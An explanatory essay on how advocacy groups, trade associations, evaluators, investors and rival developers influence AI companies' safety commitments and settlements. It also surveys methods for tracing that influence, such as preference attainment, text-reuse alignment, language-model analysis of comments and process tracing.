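# How outside parties shape AI developers' safety commitments and regulatory agreements, and how their influence is traced

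## What do AI developers sign, and who else has a hand in it?

Companies that build advanced AI systems make safety promises in several kinds of document. Some are settlements with government enforcers, which a court can enforce. Others are pledges to a government that carry no penalty if broken, or policies that a company writes for itself and posts on its website. The company signs or publishes the text, and sometimes a public authority signs it too. Other people often care just as much about the wording, including campaigners, trade associations, competing developers, organisations that test AI models, investors, and families who have sued. They press for particular terms and occasionally write them.

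Clause 11 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, concerns the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's for-profit company. The committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The text doesn't show who wanted this clause. One official signed for the state and one lawyer for OpenAI, and the text mentions no outside group. A day later, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) listed the same power among the commitments that Delaware's attorney general had secured. But OpenAI had announced a similar power thirteen months earlier, in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The campaign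 group Not For Private Gain wrote in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the final terms met many of the concerns it had raised in a letter that May. So state officials, OpenAI and the campaigners all have some claim to the clause. Judging these claims requires some knowledge of what kind of document it is and who could influence it before it was signed.

### The texts, from most to least binding

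A **consent judgment** is the most binding of these agreements because a company that breaks it is disobeying a court. The two sides of a lawsuit negotiate a settlement, and a judge reviews it and enters it as the court's own judgment. On 26 August 2026, twenty-nine states and Meta asked a federal judge in California to enter one to end a case about harm to teenagers on Facebook and Instagram. Their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) describes more than two years of settlement talks among lawyers and technical experts. It also sets out the judge's test, which is that the deal must be "fair, reasonable and equitable" and must not violate the law or public policy. The test doesn't require the judge to ask who proposed each term, so records of the approval stage are little help in tracing where the terms came from. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media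 use* (2026) reports that an independent auditor will check compliance and report to a committee of attorneys general, and that the courts keep the power to enforce the judgment.

Outsiders have the best chance of influencing a consent judgment while the two sides are still negotiating, which they do in private. After that there is little time. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026), a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reported on 4 September that the judge had approved the deal, so anyone who wanted to object between filing and approval had nine days at most. The Meta case was about social media, not AI models, but Colorado's attorney general drew a comparison with AI chatbots on the day of the settlement, according to *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (Whitford and Miller, 2026).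 *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that on 14 October eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. If those suits settle, a consent judgment is one likely form.

A **consent order** comes from an agency, which in the United States is usually the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the enforcer of consumer protection law. The company signs the order, usually without admitting that it broke the law, and gives up its right to challenge it in court. The FTC has increasingly resolved disputes this way over the past twenty to thirty years and can impose penalties on a company that violates an order (Villafranco and deLorimier, 2026).

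Outsiders have a fixed moment to speak on a consent order, but it comes late. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) the procedure runs as follows:

1. The company signs a proposed agreement, which stays off the public record until the commissioners accept it.
2. On acceptance the FTC publishes the agreement with an explanation and takes comments, normally for 30 days, from anyone interested.
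3. The commissioners then either withdraw their acceptance or make the order final.

The commissioners may also issue the final order before the comments arrive and decide afterwards that it needs changing. If the company refuses the change, they have to open another proceeding. By the time the public can read the terms, the agency has already agreed to them once, and changing them takes extra work.

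Few people have commented on the FTC's proposed orders in AI cases so far. The FTC accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of falsely advertising 98 percent accuracy. It proposed an order in April 2025 and made it final on 21 August, according to the law firm Hudson Cook's *FTC Issues Final Order Against AI Developer Over False Accuracy Claims*. The FTC received two comments and approved the order 3–0. In August 2026 it made final its orders against Cox Media Group and two partner firms, which had sold a supposed AI system under the name "Active Listening". It again received two comments, and PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* notes that the announcement did not describe them. Two cases are a small sample, and both were about advertising claims. An order over the safety of a leading model might well draw many more comments.

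The FTC can also set aside consent orders. In December 2025 it did so with its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, which had banned the company from offering any tool that generates consumer reviews. The commissioners concluded that the original complaint had not adequately pleaded a violation, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*. The FTC sometimes files a proposed order in federal court instead of issuing the order itself, as it did in Arizona with the company Air AI. Such orders gain the force of law once a judge signs them. The 30-day comment rule covers only the commission's own orders, so outsiders don't get even that chance to weigh in on orders filed in court.

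A **memorandum of understanding** (MOU) is a written agreement between a company and an authority, and its force depends on its terms. In OpenAI's MOU, California's attorney general agreed not to object to the company's restructuring as long as OpenAI's representations held true. Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone. The agreement sets no fines. The parties held no comment period on the text, so outsiders could only try to influence it by writing to the attorney general's office during its review. After the signing, the one opening left for outsiders is that the attorney general may hire experts, at the nonprofit's expense, to help review certain major transactions.

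A **code of practice** is a set of measures that a company can adopt to show that it complies with a law. The main one for AI is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to accompany the EU's AI Act. Companies choose whether to sign, but the Act binds them either way and the Commission enforces it, so signing mostly determines how a company will show that it complies. Outsiders had more opportunity to shape this text than any of the others, since academics, civil society groups and companies commented on successive drafts.

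A **voluntary pledge** is a public promise to a government with no penalty written into it. In September 2026, for example, six company executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Nobody has a formal right to comment on a pledge, so outsiders have to reach whoever is drafting it before it is signed. Afterwards, the public often depends on the companies' own accounts of their progress, such as OpenAI's (2025) report on its voluntary commitments. A company that advertises a promise and then breaks it may still face a claim of deception under consumer law. The attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October make a similar claim. They say OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as a safe product even though its design put children in serious danger.

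A **safety framework** is a developer's own policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's, the Preparedness Framework, needs no outside signature, and the company enforces it and can rewrite it. Outsiders are involved mostly by invitation. In 2024, for example, OpenAI wrote that it was developing collaborations with third-party safety organisations for independent assessments of its models. Self-imposed rules are vulnerable when a company changes hands. Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features. When it went into bankruptcy, Alaska's acting attorney general warned that a future buyer could reverse those limits, according to Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*.

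The ranking is approximate. A vague clause in a consent judgment may constrain a company less than a precise one in an MOU, and a board that takes a framework seriously can stop a release that no court would have stopped.

### Who counts as an outside party

An outside party is anyone other than the company that a commitment or agreement binds and the public authority that accepts it. Attorneys general are therefore not outside parties to the agreements they sign, however hard they press the company. Hired lawyers and advisers are grouped with their clients. For example, the law firms Davis Polk and Covington signed the joint motion as Meta's lawyers, so they are grouped with Meta, as the investment bank Moelis is with Delaware's attorney general, whom it advised on OpenAI.

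**Advocacy groups** are the most visible kind of outside party. They include Not For Private Gain and EPIC, a privacy organisation that followed the Meta case. They seldom sign anything, so they work through letters, comments and publicity. They have a reason to claim success afterwards because their supporters want to see it. They also have a reason to complain, and Calvert observes that they are rarely satisfied with settlements.

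A **lobbyist** whom OpenAI pays to argue about OpenAI's own obligations counts as part of OpenAI. A **trade association** counts as an outside party even if the signing company belongs to it, because it represents members whose interests differ and can ask for things that no single member wants to request under its own name.

**Evaluators** such as METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, depend on developers for access to those models. The access gives them expert knowledge of a framework's weak points, and their dependence gives them a reason to be tactful. Government testing institutes also count as evaluators when they test a model without accepting any promise from its developer about it.

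**Funders and investors** can affect safety commitments without ever mentioning a safety clause. According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders in OpenAI's for-profit company can remove its directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This power gives investors influence over who carries out the company's promises, but it does not extend to the chair of the safety committee, who cannot sit on that board. Philanthropic funders are less directly involved because they support advocacy groups and evaluators, and any influence they have appears under the grantee's name.

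**Private plaintiffs** often sign agreements with AI developers. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Megan Garcia, who had sued after her teenage son's death by suicide, and the defendants also settled four other cases. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (2026) that the terms were not immediately available. No public authority was part of the deal, so nobody had a duty to explain it to the public, and outsiders could not see at the time what the families had obtained on safety, if anything.

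**Rival developers** are also outside parties to each other's commitments. When six companies sign one pledge, they make six promises, since each can keep or break only its own, so each company is an insider to one promise and an outside party to the other five. It may want loose wording for itself and strict wording for a competitor, or it may ask for a strict common term because it already meets the standard and the others would have to pay to catch up. Such a request may be a sincere safety proposal, a way to raise rivals' costs, or both, and an observer can't tell which from the wording alone.

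Google and TikTok were not parties to the Meta settlement, yet about $5.3 billion of Meta's payment depends, in Calvert's account, on both companies adopting similar time limits, night-time blocks and age checks and each paying a similar sum. On the day of the deal, Meta (2026) publicly called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. If TikTok ever signs matching terms, Meta will be an outside party to that agreement that asked for them.

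### Access, request, drafting and effect

People who write about influence often conflate four things. A party may have had **access** to the decision-makers, **requested** a term, **drafted** its wording, or had an **effect**, meaning that without the party the term would have been absent, weaker or later.

Access is the easiest to show but proves the least about influence. The two people or groups who commented on the Workado order had access, which the public rule guaranteed them. A meeting in an official's diary also shows only access. Access isn't necessary for influence either, since a family that sues a company or a newspaper that embarrasses one can change the company's behaviour without a meeting.

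Outside influence is easier to trace when a request is written and dated. Not For Private Gain made its request in a May 2025 letter, so the group could later compare the outcome with what it had asked for. Even if the two match, the authority may already have had the same idea, or the company may have been willing all along.

The drafter of a term writes its wording but need not be the person who wanted it, as when a lawyer writes down what other people have decided. When Character.AI's cases settled, the parties asked the court for a pause so that they could draft the formal documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). The judge had no part in the wording. Clause 9 of OpenAI's memorandum quotes a resolution of OpenAI's own nonprofit board, dated 15 September 2024, so California's attorney general obtained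 a commitment partly in OpenAI's words.

Most people use "influence" to mean effect, which is the hardest kind to establish because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. EPIC, in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), called the deal "the product of years of pressure from advocates, families, and Attorneys General". That may be true, but EPIC credits three groups at once, one of which had filed the lawsuit, and offers no way to tell how the settlement would have looked without the advocates.

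The dates narrow down what outside parties could have contributed to the halt clause. OpenAI announced on 16 September 2024 that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Delaware's attorney general opened her review on 9 October, and the campaigners sent their letter the following May, so neither can have originated the committee's power to delay. They may have widened it, since halting a model that has passed the company's own thresholds sounds like more than a delay. The 2024 board resolution would settle this, but Not For Private Gain believes it is not public. Outside parties may also have preserved the power. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that, on the campaigners' reading, would have given the nonprofit no oversight of the business, leaving a nonprofit safety committee with little to halt. Outside parties can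 also help move a term from a company announcement, which the directors may revise, into an agreement that a state can enforce in court. Comparing only the wording of the 2024 and 2025 texts would miss both of these effects.

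## How can an outside party's effect on a term be shown?

Nobody can observe how a settlement would have read without a campaign group's involvement, so researchers have to estimate the group's effect. Political scientists have faced the same problem for decades in studying how lobbyists affect laws. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) reviews three methods: asking participants who had influence, measuring whether the outcome moved towards what a group wanted, and reconstructing the decision step by step. More recently, researchers have used software to look for wording that passed from one document to another.

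An invented case, with invented numbers throughout, will help to compare these methods. An attorney general is negotiating a settlement with an AI developer. Her first draft gives the developer 30 days to report a serious incident. A campaign group writes to ask for 3 days, a trade association asks for 45, and the final settlement sets 15.

### Asking the people involved

The simplest method is to survey groups about their own or each other's influence, or to survey outside experts. Researchers call the result **attributed influence**. Respondents can draw on everything they know, including private phone calls that left no record, so in principle their answers cover every way a group might have had an effect.

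Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 10 the campaign group rates its own influence on the 15-day deadline at 8, the attorney general's office rates the group at 3, and the trade association rates it at 9. The average is 6.7, but it means very little because each respondent has a reason to distort the answer. The campaigners have supporters to please, officials like to appear independent, and a trade association can use a powerful opponent to alarm its own members. A group may also play down its influence so that opponents don't organise against it. When Dür and a colleague surveyed groups about European trade policy, non-governmental organisations complained that business had far more influence than they did, and business lobbyists complained of the reverse. Outside experts have less at stake, but they may repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful, or what they have read in academic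 studies.

Even so, testimony is sometimes the only evidence of how an idea travelled. *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014) quotes Mitt Romney, the former governor of Massachusetts, as saying that his state got the idea of requiring people to buy health insurance from the Republican politician Newt Gingrich. Gingrich, he said, had got it from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Comparing documents wouldn't show that an idea was passed on in conversation. Romney was also crediting someone else, which makes him a little more believable than a group that claims credit for itself, though his party had turned against the idea by 2010 and he may have been glad to share the responsibility.

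### Measuring how far the outcome moved

**Preference attainment** replaces opinions about influence with a distance. Let *p* be the position that a party asked for, *d* the first draft and *f* the final text, all on the same scale. Then:

attainment = |p − d| − |p − f|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts, not its sign. A positive score means the text moved towards the party. The campaign group scores |3 − 30| − |3 − 15| = 27 − 12 = 15 days. The trade association scores |45 − 30| − |45 − 15| = 15 − 30 = −15 days. According to Dür, the political scientists Schneider and Baltz used this kind of calculation on 15 legislative proposals of the European Commission. They compared how far each group's ideal position was from a national ministry's opening position with how far it was from the country's final position.

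The formula doesn't measure effect, although it is easy to read it that way. Let *c* be the deadline that the attorney general would have set if the campaign group had never written to her. The group's effect is then:

effect = |p − c| − |p − f|

Researchers who use the first draft in place of *c* assume that the draft would otherwise have gone through unchanged. If the attorney general had already decided to halve her 30 days, then *c* is 15 and the group had no effect, despite its score of 15. If the trade association was about to win its 45 days and the group's letter stopped it, the effect is |3 − 45| − |3 − 15| = 30 days, twice the score. Dür discusses this second possibility as counteractive lobbying. A group that works only to prevent a worse outcome may appear to have achieved nothing.

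The score also depends on when the measuring starts. If, before the attorney general wrote anything down, the group had talked her into 3 days, the first draft and the final text would both have contained the 3-day term, and the group would have scored zero despite succeeding completely. Dür gives the example of an EU directive that passes with hardly any lobbying. An observer might conclude that interest groups were ineffective, even though they had shaped the proposal before the Commission published it.

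Strategic overasking is harder to correct for. Suppose the campaign group would have been content with 20 days but asked for 3 to leave room for bargaining. Its true position gives a score of |20 − 30| − |20 − 15| = 5 days, a third of the 15 calculated from its letter. Interviews don't reliably reveal the true position, because participants may keep presenting their bargaining position as their real one after negotiations end.

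Most agreements contain many terms, and parties don't care about them equally. Dür points out that a group that succeeds on 20 percent of the issues looks weak, but is quite influential if those are the only issues that matter to it. Conversely, a developer could concede eight minor requests from a campaign group in order to refuse the two that would have burdened it, and a simple count would put the campaigners' success rate at 80 percent.

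One variant compares parties in pairs. The party whose position was closer to the final text gets a point, or each gets half a point if they were equally close. Here the campaign group beats the trade association because its position was 12 days from the outcome and the association's was 30 days away. But if the developer had asked for 20 days, it would have beaten both only because its request was in the middle. Dür suspects that this explains an odd result from the 1992 climate convention, in which the United States scored far below the EU and Japan. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, since *n* parties make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for ten parties.

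Deadlines can be compared as numbers, but most terms can't. For example, there is no obvious scale for how independent a safety committee is. Klüver (2009), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence Using Quantitative Text Analysis*, proposed extracting positions from documents by comparing the texts that interest groups submit with the final policy. In her test case, hand coding and two automatic methods gave highly correlated results. In a working paper, she then planned a comparison across 15 EU policy issues using one of those methods, Wordfish, which places documents along a line according to how often each uses each word. Bunea and Ibenskas questioned whether such methods suit the study of interest groups, and Klüver (2015) replied that none of their objections prevents researchers from using them successfully. Even if she is right about EU consultations, a settlement clause of two or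 three lines has too few words for a method that relies on word counts.

A more basic obstacle for AI agreements is that *d* cannot be calculated without an earlier draft. The drafters of the EU's code of practice circulated successive versions, so the calculation is at least possible there. For a memorandum of understanding or a court settlement, the public usually sees only the final text.

### Comparing the wording

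A campaign group's claim to have shaped a settlement is more plausible if the settlement contains wording from the group's letter. **Text reuse** methods measure how much wording two documents share.

A common starting point is to cut each text into short sequences of words and see how many they have in common. The **Jaccard overlap** is the number of sequences that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either:

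J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the campaign group's letter proposes "the developer must report any incident" and the settlement contains "the developer must report and explain any incident". The letter's phrase has five pairs of neighbouring words ("the developer", "developer must" and so on) and the settlement's has seven. Four pairs appear in both and eight appear in at least one, so the overlap is 4/8, or 0.5.

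This comparison works only because the two texts are about the same length. If the same sentence appeared in a settlement of 2,001 words in which no pair of adjacent words repeats, the overlap would fall to 4/2,001, or about 0.002. The overlap score would therefore barely show the influence of lobbyists who got one clause into a long document.

**Local alignment** avoids this problem by looking for the best-matching stretch and ignoring everything around it. The usual method is the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which biologists developed to compare genetic sequences. It fills in a chart with one text down the side and the other across the top. Each cell H(i, j) holds the best score of any matching stretch that ends at word *i* of one text and word *j* of the other:

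H(i, j) = the largest of
- 0
- H(i − 1, j − 1) + s
- H(i − 1, j) − g
- H(i, j − 1) − g

Here *s* is the reward if the two words match or the penalty if they don't, and *g* is the penalty for a gap, meaning a word that one text has and the other lacks. The cells along the outer edge start at 0. The 0 in the list lets a new stretch begin anywhere, so unrelated text before the borrowed passage can't drag the score down. With +2 for a match and −1 for a mismatch or a gap, the invented example gives this chart:

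| | the | developer | must | report | and | explain | any | incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **developer** | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **must** | 0 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **report** | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| **any** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| **incident** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 10 |

The score reaches 8 after the four matching words, drops by a point each for "and" and "explain", and ends at 10. It would still be 10 if the sentence were in the middle of a 900-page law. But if the settlement used "may" instead of "must", the score would fall only to 7, even though the developer would no longer have to report anything. Researchers can therefore use a high score to decide where to look, but somebody still has to read the two passages.

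Wilkerson and colleagues used a version of this method to trace ideas through the US Congress of 2009–10. They compared single characters instead of words, and deducted 5 points for opening a gap and half a point for each character in it. One insertion of 20 characters lowers the score by 15 points, while 20 scattered one-character insertions lower it by 110. This suits legislation because drafters often add a whole phrase to a borrowed sentence.

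Their collection contained 28,891 versions of 11,081 bills, with 119,704 distinct sections and 7.2 billion possible pairs. They kept only the roughly 1.6 million pairs that shared at least five ten-word sequences. To find out what the scores meant, two of the authors and an assistant read 3,400 matches that involved the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Only about 16 percent contained a shared policy idea. The largest group was boilerplate, such as standard sections that set up a commission or require a report.

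After the researchers trained a program to remove boilerplate, a cutoff score of 1,046 caught 97.3 percent of the truly shared ideas, but only 65 percent of the matches above the cutoff were real. Most of the false matches were boilerplate that the program had missed, and the researchers tightened the filter before producing their main results.

The study found that 312 of the law's 432 substantive sections matched sections of earlier bills, 204 of them by the main count. Only four of those bills had become law. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the matching House bills and more than a fifth of the matching Senate bills, although every Republican in Congress opposed the law. Counting only votes or successful bills would have missed these contributions.

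One provision can be used to check the method because other evidence points to its source. The law requires larger employers to give breastfeeding employees time and a private place to express milk. The software matched this section to bills that Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative Carolyn Maloney had introduced in 2009. The matching passages made up only 59 and 55 percent of the two sections, so a measure of overall similarity might have missed the match. Maloney's website described how she had worked with Merkley to get their provision into the law. She had an interest in saying so, but her account fits the dates and the wording.

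Other researchers have applied the method to lobbyists' drafts. *The Legislative Influence Detector* (2016) describes a tool that compares bills in US state legislatures with each other and with model legislation, which is ready-made text that interest groups offer to lawmakers. The paper reports 14,137 cases in which a bill reused text from model legislation and 45,405 in which one bill reused text from another. The collection held more than 500,000 state bills and 2,400 model texts, according to the project page, Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*. For each document, the tool first runs a quick search for the 100 most similar ones, then aligns only those with it.

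The project's developers found that matches were decent only at scores above 100, which requires at least 50 matching words at two points a word. The Congress study's cutoff of 1,046 requires at least 523 matching characters, roughly a long paragraph. Most contested terms in AI agreements are shorter than that. A 25-word clause copied exactly from a campaigner's letter would score 50 and be excluded from the results. Tracing single clauses requires either a much lower cutoff, which produces many more false matches, or comparing the documents by eye.

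Matching text doesn't show who copied whom. The project's page shows a Wisconsin abortion bill of 2015 that matches a Louisiana bill of 2012 almost word for word. The Wisconsin drafters may have copied Louisiana's bill, or the drafters in both states may have worked from a third text. *Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws*, by Burgess, Giraudy and Adar, describes a system that groups bills with shared text and reconstructs a likely common original, which can point to an unpublished model bill. Shared sources are likely to be a frequent problem with AI commitments, since campaigners, officials and companies all read the same published frameworks and laws. If a settlement and a campaigner's letter both use the California statute's definition of an incident, the letter may have had no effect on the settlement.

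Copying can also run in the other direction. Wilkerson and colleagues warn that most laws are public as bills for months or years before they pass, so the bill that became law may be the source of the bills that resemble it. They state that text reuse methods cannot establish causality, and that their claims about influence in particular cases rest on assumptions and contextual evidence.

In *Text as Policy*, Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018) claim only to measure how similar two policies are. They ran the same algorithm on about 500,000 state bills and tested it in three ways. Bills from ideologically similar sponsors shared more text. So did bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures had classed as covering the same policy. States also shared more text when earlier research had found that policies spread between them. These tests show that shared wording is a good sign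 of shared policy, but they don't show who was responsible for the wording or the policy.

Comparing texts can miss borrowed ideas. According to the Center for Public Integrity, reporters at USA TODAY and the Arizona Republic scored bills out of 100 for likely copying from model legislation and used only those that scored at least 80. The reporters estimated that another 10,000 bills below that score were probably copies too. The system didn't flag bills in which lawmakers had put a borrowed idea into their own words.

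### Using language models to read the texts

Large language models can recognise the same request in different words, so they may help when a term paraphrases what an outside party asked for. The most thorough attempts so far concern US federal rulemaking, in which agencies publish a proposed rule, take public comments and then issue a final rule. This gives researchers an earlier draft, a dated set of requests and a final text, which AI settlements rarely provide together.

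Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies. They used language models to split the rules into provisions and the comments into claims, match the claims to the provisions, and judge whether the agency had taken up a commenter's wording. Agencies directly took up the wording of 10.8 percent of comments matched to a provision they had changed, and seemed to respond to the substance of another 11.8 percent in their own words. For comments matched to newly added provisions, the figures were 26 and 32 percent.

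These figures cover only comments that already matched a change, so they are much higher than the chance that any given comment will succeed. They also depend on a model's labels. When people checked 70 cases blind, they confirmed 80 percent of the model's labels for direct uptake. If that error rate held throughout, the two shares would be nearer 9 and 21 percent, before adding any cases the model missed.

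When the Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, it took the unusual step of citing individual comments by number. An earlier researcher had used those citations to recover about 1,200 links between comments and responses. Tested against these links, the DOCKET system found 88 percent of them. This shows that it is good at identifying which comment an agency was answering, but not that the comment changed the rule. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) cites a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the citations of comments came with no change to the rule's text in response.

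Fan and Yao's own study of the US Environmental Protection Agency gives some idea of how often a requested change would have happened anyway. They split proposed rules into 12,243 separate obligations and checked which ones changed in the final version. Obligations that five or more commenters had addressed changed 69.0 percent of the time, compared with 51.5 percent for the rest. Within a single rulemaking, the difference was too uncertain to tell from chance, and most of the changes were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned. If a group can show only that a clause changed after it complained, the change may well have happened anyway, since about half of the obligations that drew little or no comment also changed. Some of those changes could still reflect private lobbying that the comments don't record.

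They also tested whether a measure of text similarity could separate editorial changes from substantive ones, but it did not reliably match their own blind reading. A small change of wording can alter what a company must do, and a complete rewrite can leave the duty the same.

*Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) matched lobby groups' position papers to members' speeches and the amendments they proposed. It used machine-written summaries for part of the comparison, which helps to catch an idea that a member has reworded. But an amendment is a member's proposal, and a match with one shows at most that a lobby group and a member wanted the same thing.

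Language models now help to find shared wording, but they may also make it weaker evidence of influence. Spangher and colleagues note that people have started to draft comments with these models, and that at least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to analyse comments. If campaigners and officials ask similar models to draft a clause on the same subject, they may get similar sentences without either side copying the other.

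### Reconstructing the decision

Dür found that **process tracing** was the method researchers used most often in the EU. They take one decision and look at what a group wanted, how it tried to get it, whom it reached, how officials responded and how far the result matched. He cites Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of large companies, and the Single European Act of the 1980s. Cowles relied on the group's access to the main decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in the decisions and the timing of its activity. All of this evidence would be likely if the group had been influential, but it would also be fairly likely if governments had already been moving toward the same decisions and had welcomed business support.

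That comparison between explanations is what determines how much a piece of evidence is worth. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes it explicit:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if it is false)

The fraction on the right is the **likelihood ratio**. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, because it is equally likely whether or not the claim is true. The table applies the rule to the claim that, in the invented settlement, the campaign group's letter caused the shorter deadline. The investigator initially gives this claim a 25 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 3.

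| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deadline became shorter after the letter | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 33% |
| The settlement repeats an unusual definition from the letter | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 80% |
| The attorney general's public explanation doesn't mention the letter | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 75% |

The estimate depends mostly on the odd definition, which few people would have arrived at independently. The shorter deadline barely changes the estimate, though the campaigners would put that deadline in their press release. If the definition came from a well-known statute, its probability under the rival explanation might be 0.35 instead of 0.05, and the ratio would drop to about 1.1.

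The last row concerns missing evidence. Dür worries that researchers who trace a process strictly will treat a gap in the record as proof that nothing happened. A gap matters more if influence would probably have left a record. Attorneys general seldom name the letters that persuaded them, so the lack of a named letter makes influence only a little less likely. If the law had required the office to publish every outside request it acted on, the lack of a published request would nearly rule influence out.

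Some evidence settles a question by itself. If a term was public before a group first asked for it, the group cannot have originated it, whatever the other evidence. Such dates ruled out the campaigners as the origin of the power behind OpenAI's halt clause.

The numbers in such a table are judgements, and the result is only as good as they are. An investigator who began at 10 percent instead of 25 would end at about 50 percent on the same evidence. The calculation also assumes that each row adds separate information, so two newspaper stories that both rely on the campaign group's press release should count once. The exercise mainly makes a person write down how likely the evidence would be if the group had done nothing, which people writing about influence often forget to do.

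Process tracing has other weaknesses that calculation can't fix. It relies heavily on interviews, which have the same biases as surveys. It takes so much work that researchers can study only a few cases, and they tend to choose the conflicts that drew the most public attention. Dür thinks process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it, so he recommends combining methods. He cautions that there is no general rule for what to do when their results differ.

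### Influence that leaves nothing to compare

All of these methods work best when a group asks in writing for a term to be added, so they are less suited to tracing the influence of companies, which often ask in person for a term to be removed.

When an outside party lobbies in private, researchers can see the outcome but not who wanted it, unless somebody leaks the papers. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* compared state legislation from 1995 to 2013 with nearly 1,000 proposals from a leading business lobbying group, which was possible because the proposals had leaked. The Legislative Influence Detector's developers acknowledge that they can't use model bills that aren't public, and that lobbyists can rewrite a bill to avoid detection. Disclosure laws fill some of this gap. Company lawyers generally don't publish their letters, as campaigners do, so a researcher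 who works only from published documents will tend to find the influence of people who wanted it known.

When a party keeps a term out of a text, there is no wording to match. If the trade association in the invented case had persuaded the attorney general to drop a clause on independent audits, the final settlement would lack that clause, as thousands of other settlements do. Dropped terms are easier to find in federal rulemaking because the agency has to publish its proposal first. Spangher and colleagues counted 70,279 provisions that agencies dropped between the proposed and final versions. The study of the European Parliament had 104,996 amendments but summarized only the 88,853 that modified existing articles without deleting them entirely, so lobbying to strike out an article was harder to see.

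Officials may also leave a term out before anyone objects, because they expect a fight. Dür gives the example of the European Commission, which is likely to anticipate how farm lobbies will react to any reform of agricultural policy. The lobbies then have influence without contacting the Commission. An attorney general may likewise leave out a term because they expect the developer to move its headquarters or litigate for five years. The best evidence in such cases is an internal memo or testimony from someone who was present.

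### A scale for the evidence

The cases in the following sections rest on very different kinds of evidence. The four-step scale below ranks these kinds from strongest to weakest. The scale was created for this reference and doesn't come from the political science literature.

1. **Documented drafting.** A record shows that the party wrote words that appear in the final text. A draft attached to a dated email would do, or a statement by the official who received it.
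2. **Documented request followed by a matching change.** The party asked for the term on a known date, an earlier version of the text lacked it, and a later version has it.
3. **Matching text without a record.** The final text resembles something that the party wrote earlier, but nothing shows that the people who drafted it had seen or used the party's version.
4. **Claim only.** A participant or a commentator says that the party was responsible.

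The steps rank how well the evidence connects a party to a term, not how much difference the party made. Someone who merely drafted a term could reach step 1 without having had any effect, while a family whose lawsuit frightened a company into changing its product might never get beyond step 4. Any claim of effect still leaves the question about *c* to be answered, and the scale only indicates how much evidence there is for answering it.

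Step 2 applies only to the part of a term that changed. If a company had already announced a policy and a campaign group then asked a state to make it enforceable, the group's claim can be at step 2 for the enforceability but not for the policy. A deletion counts the same way as an addition if an earlier version contained the term and there is a dated request to remove it. At step 3, a match is much weaker evidence if both texts could have drawn on a common source, and it is no evidence if the party's text came later. EPIC's statement that the Meta settlement resulted from years of pressure is at step 4 as it stands, although letters with specific demands could move parts of it to a stronger step.

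In the invented case, the campaign group reaches step 2 for a shorter deadline, because it asked for one in writing and the draft then changed. It also reaches step 2 for the unusual definition if the first draft lacked it. Nobody had asked for the number 15, so the group has no particular claim to it.

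## Which public records reveal who asked for what?

To show that a party requested or drafted a term, an investigator needs dated documents from the time of the negotiation. Several laws make such documents public, but legislators wrote them for other purposes, such as tracking paid lobbyists or policing antitrust deals, so each covers only part of what happens before a company makes a safety commitment.

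### Lobbying reports and public comments

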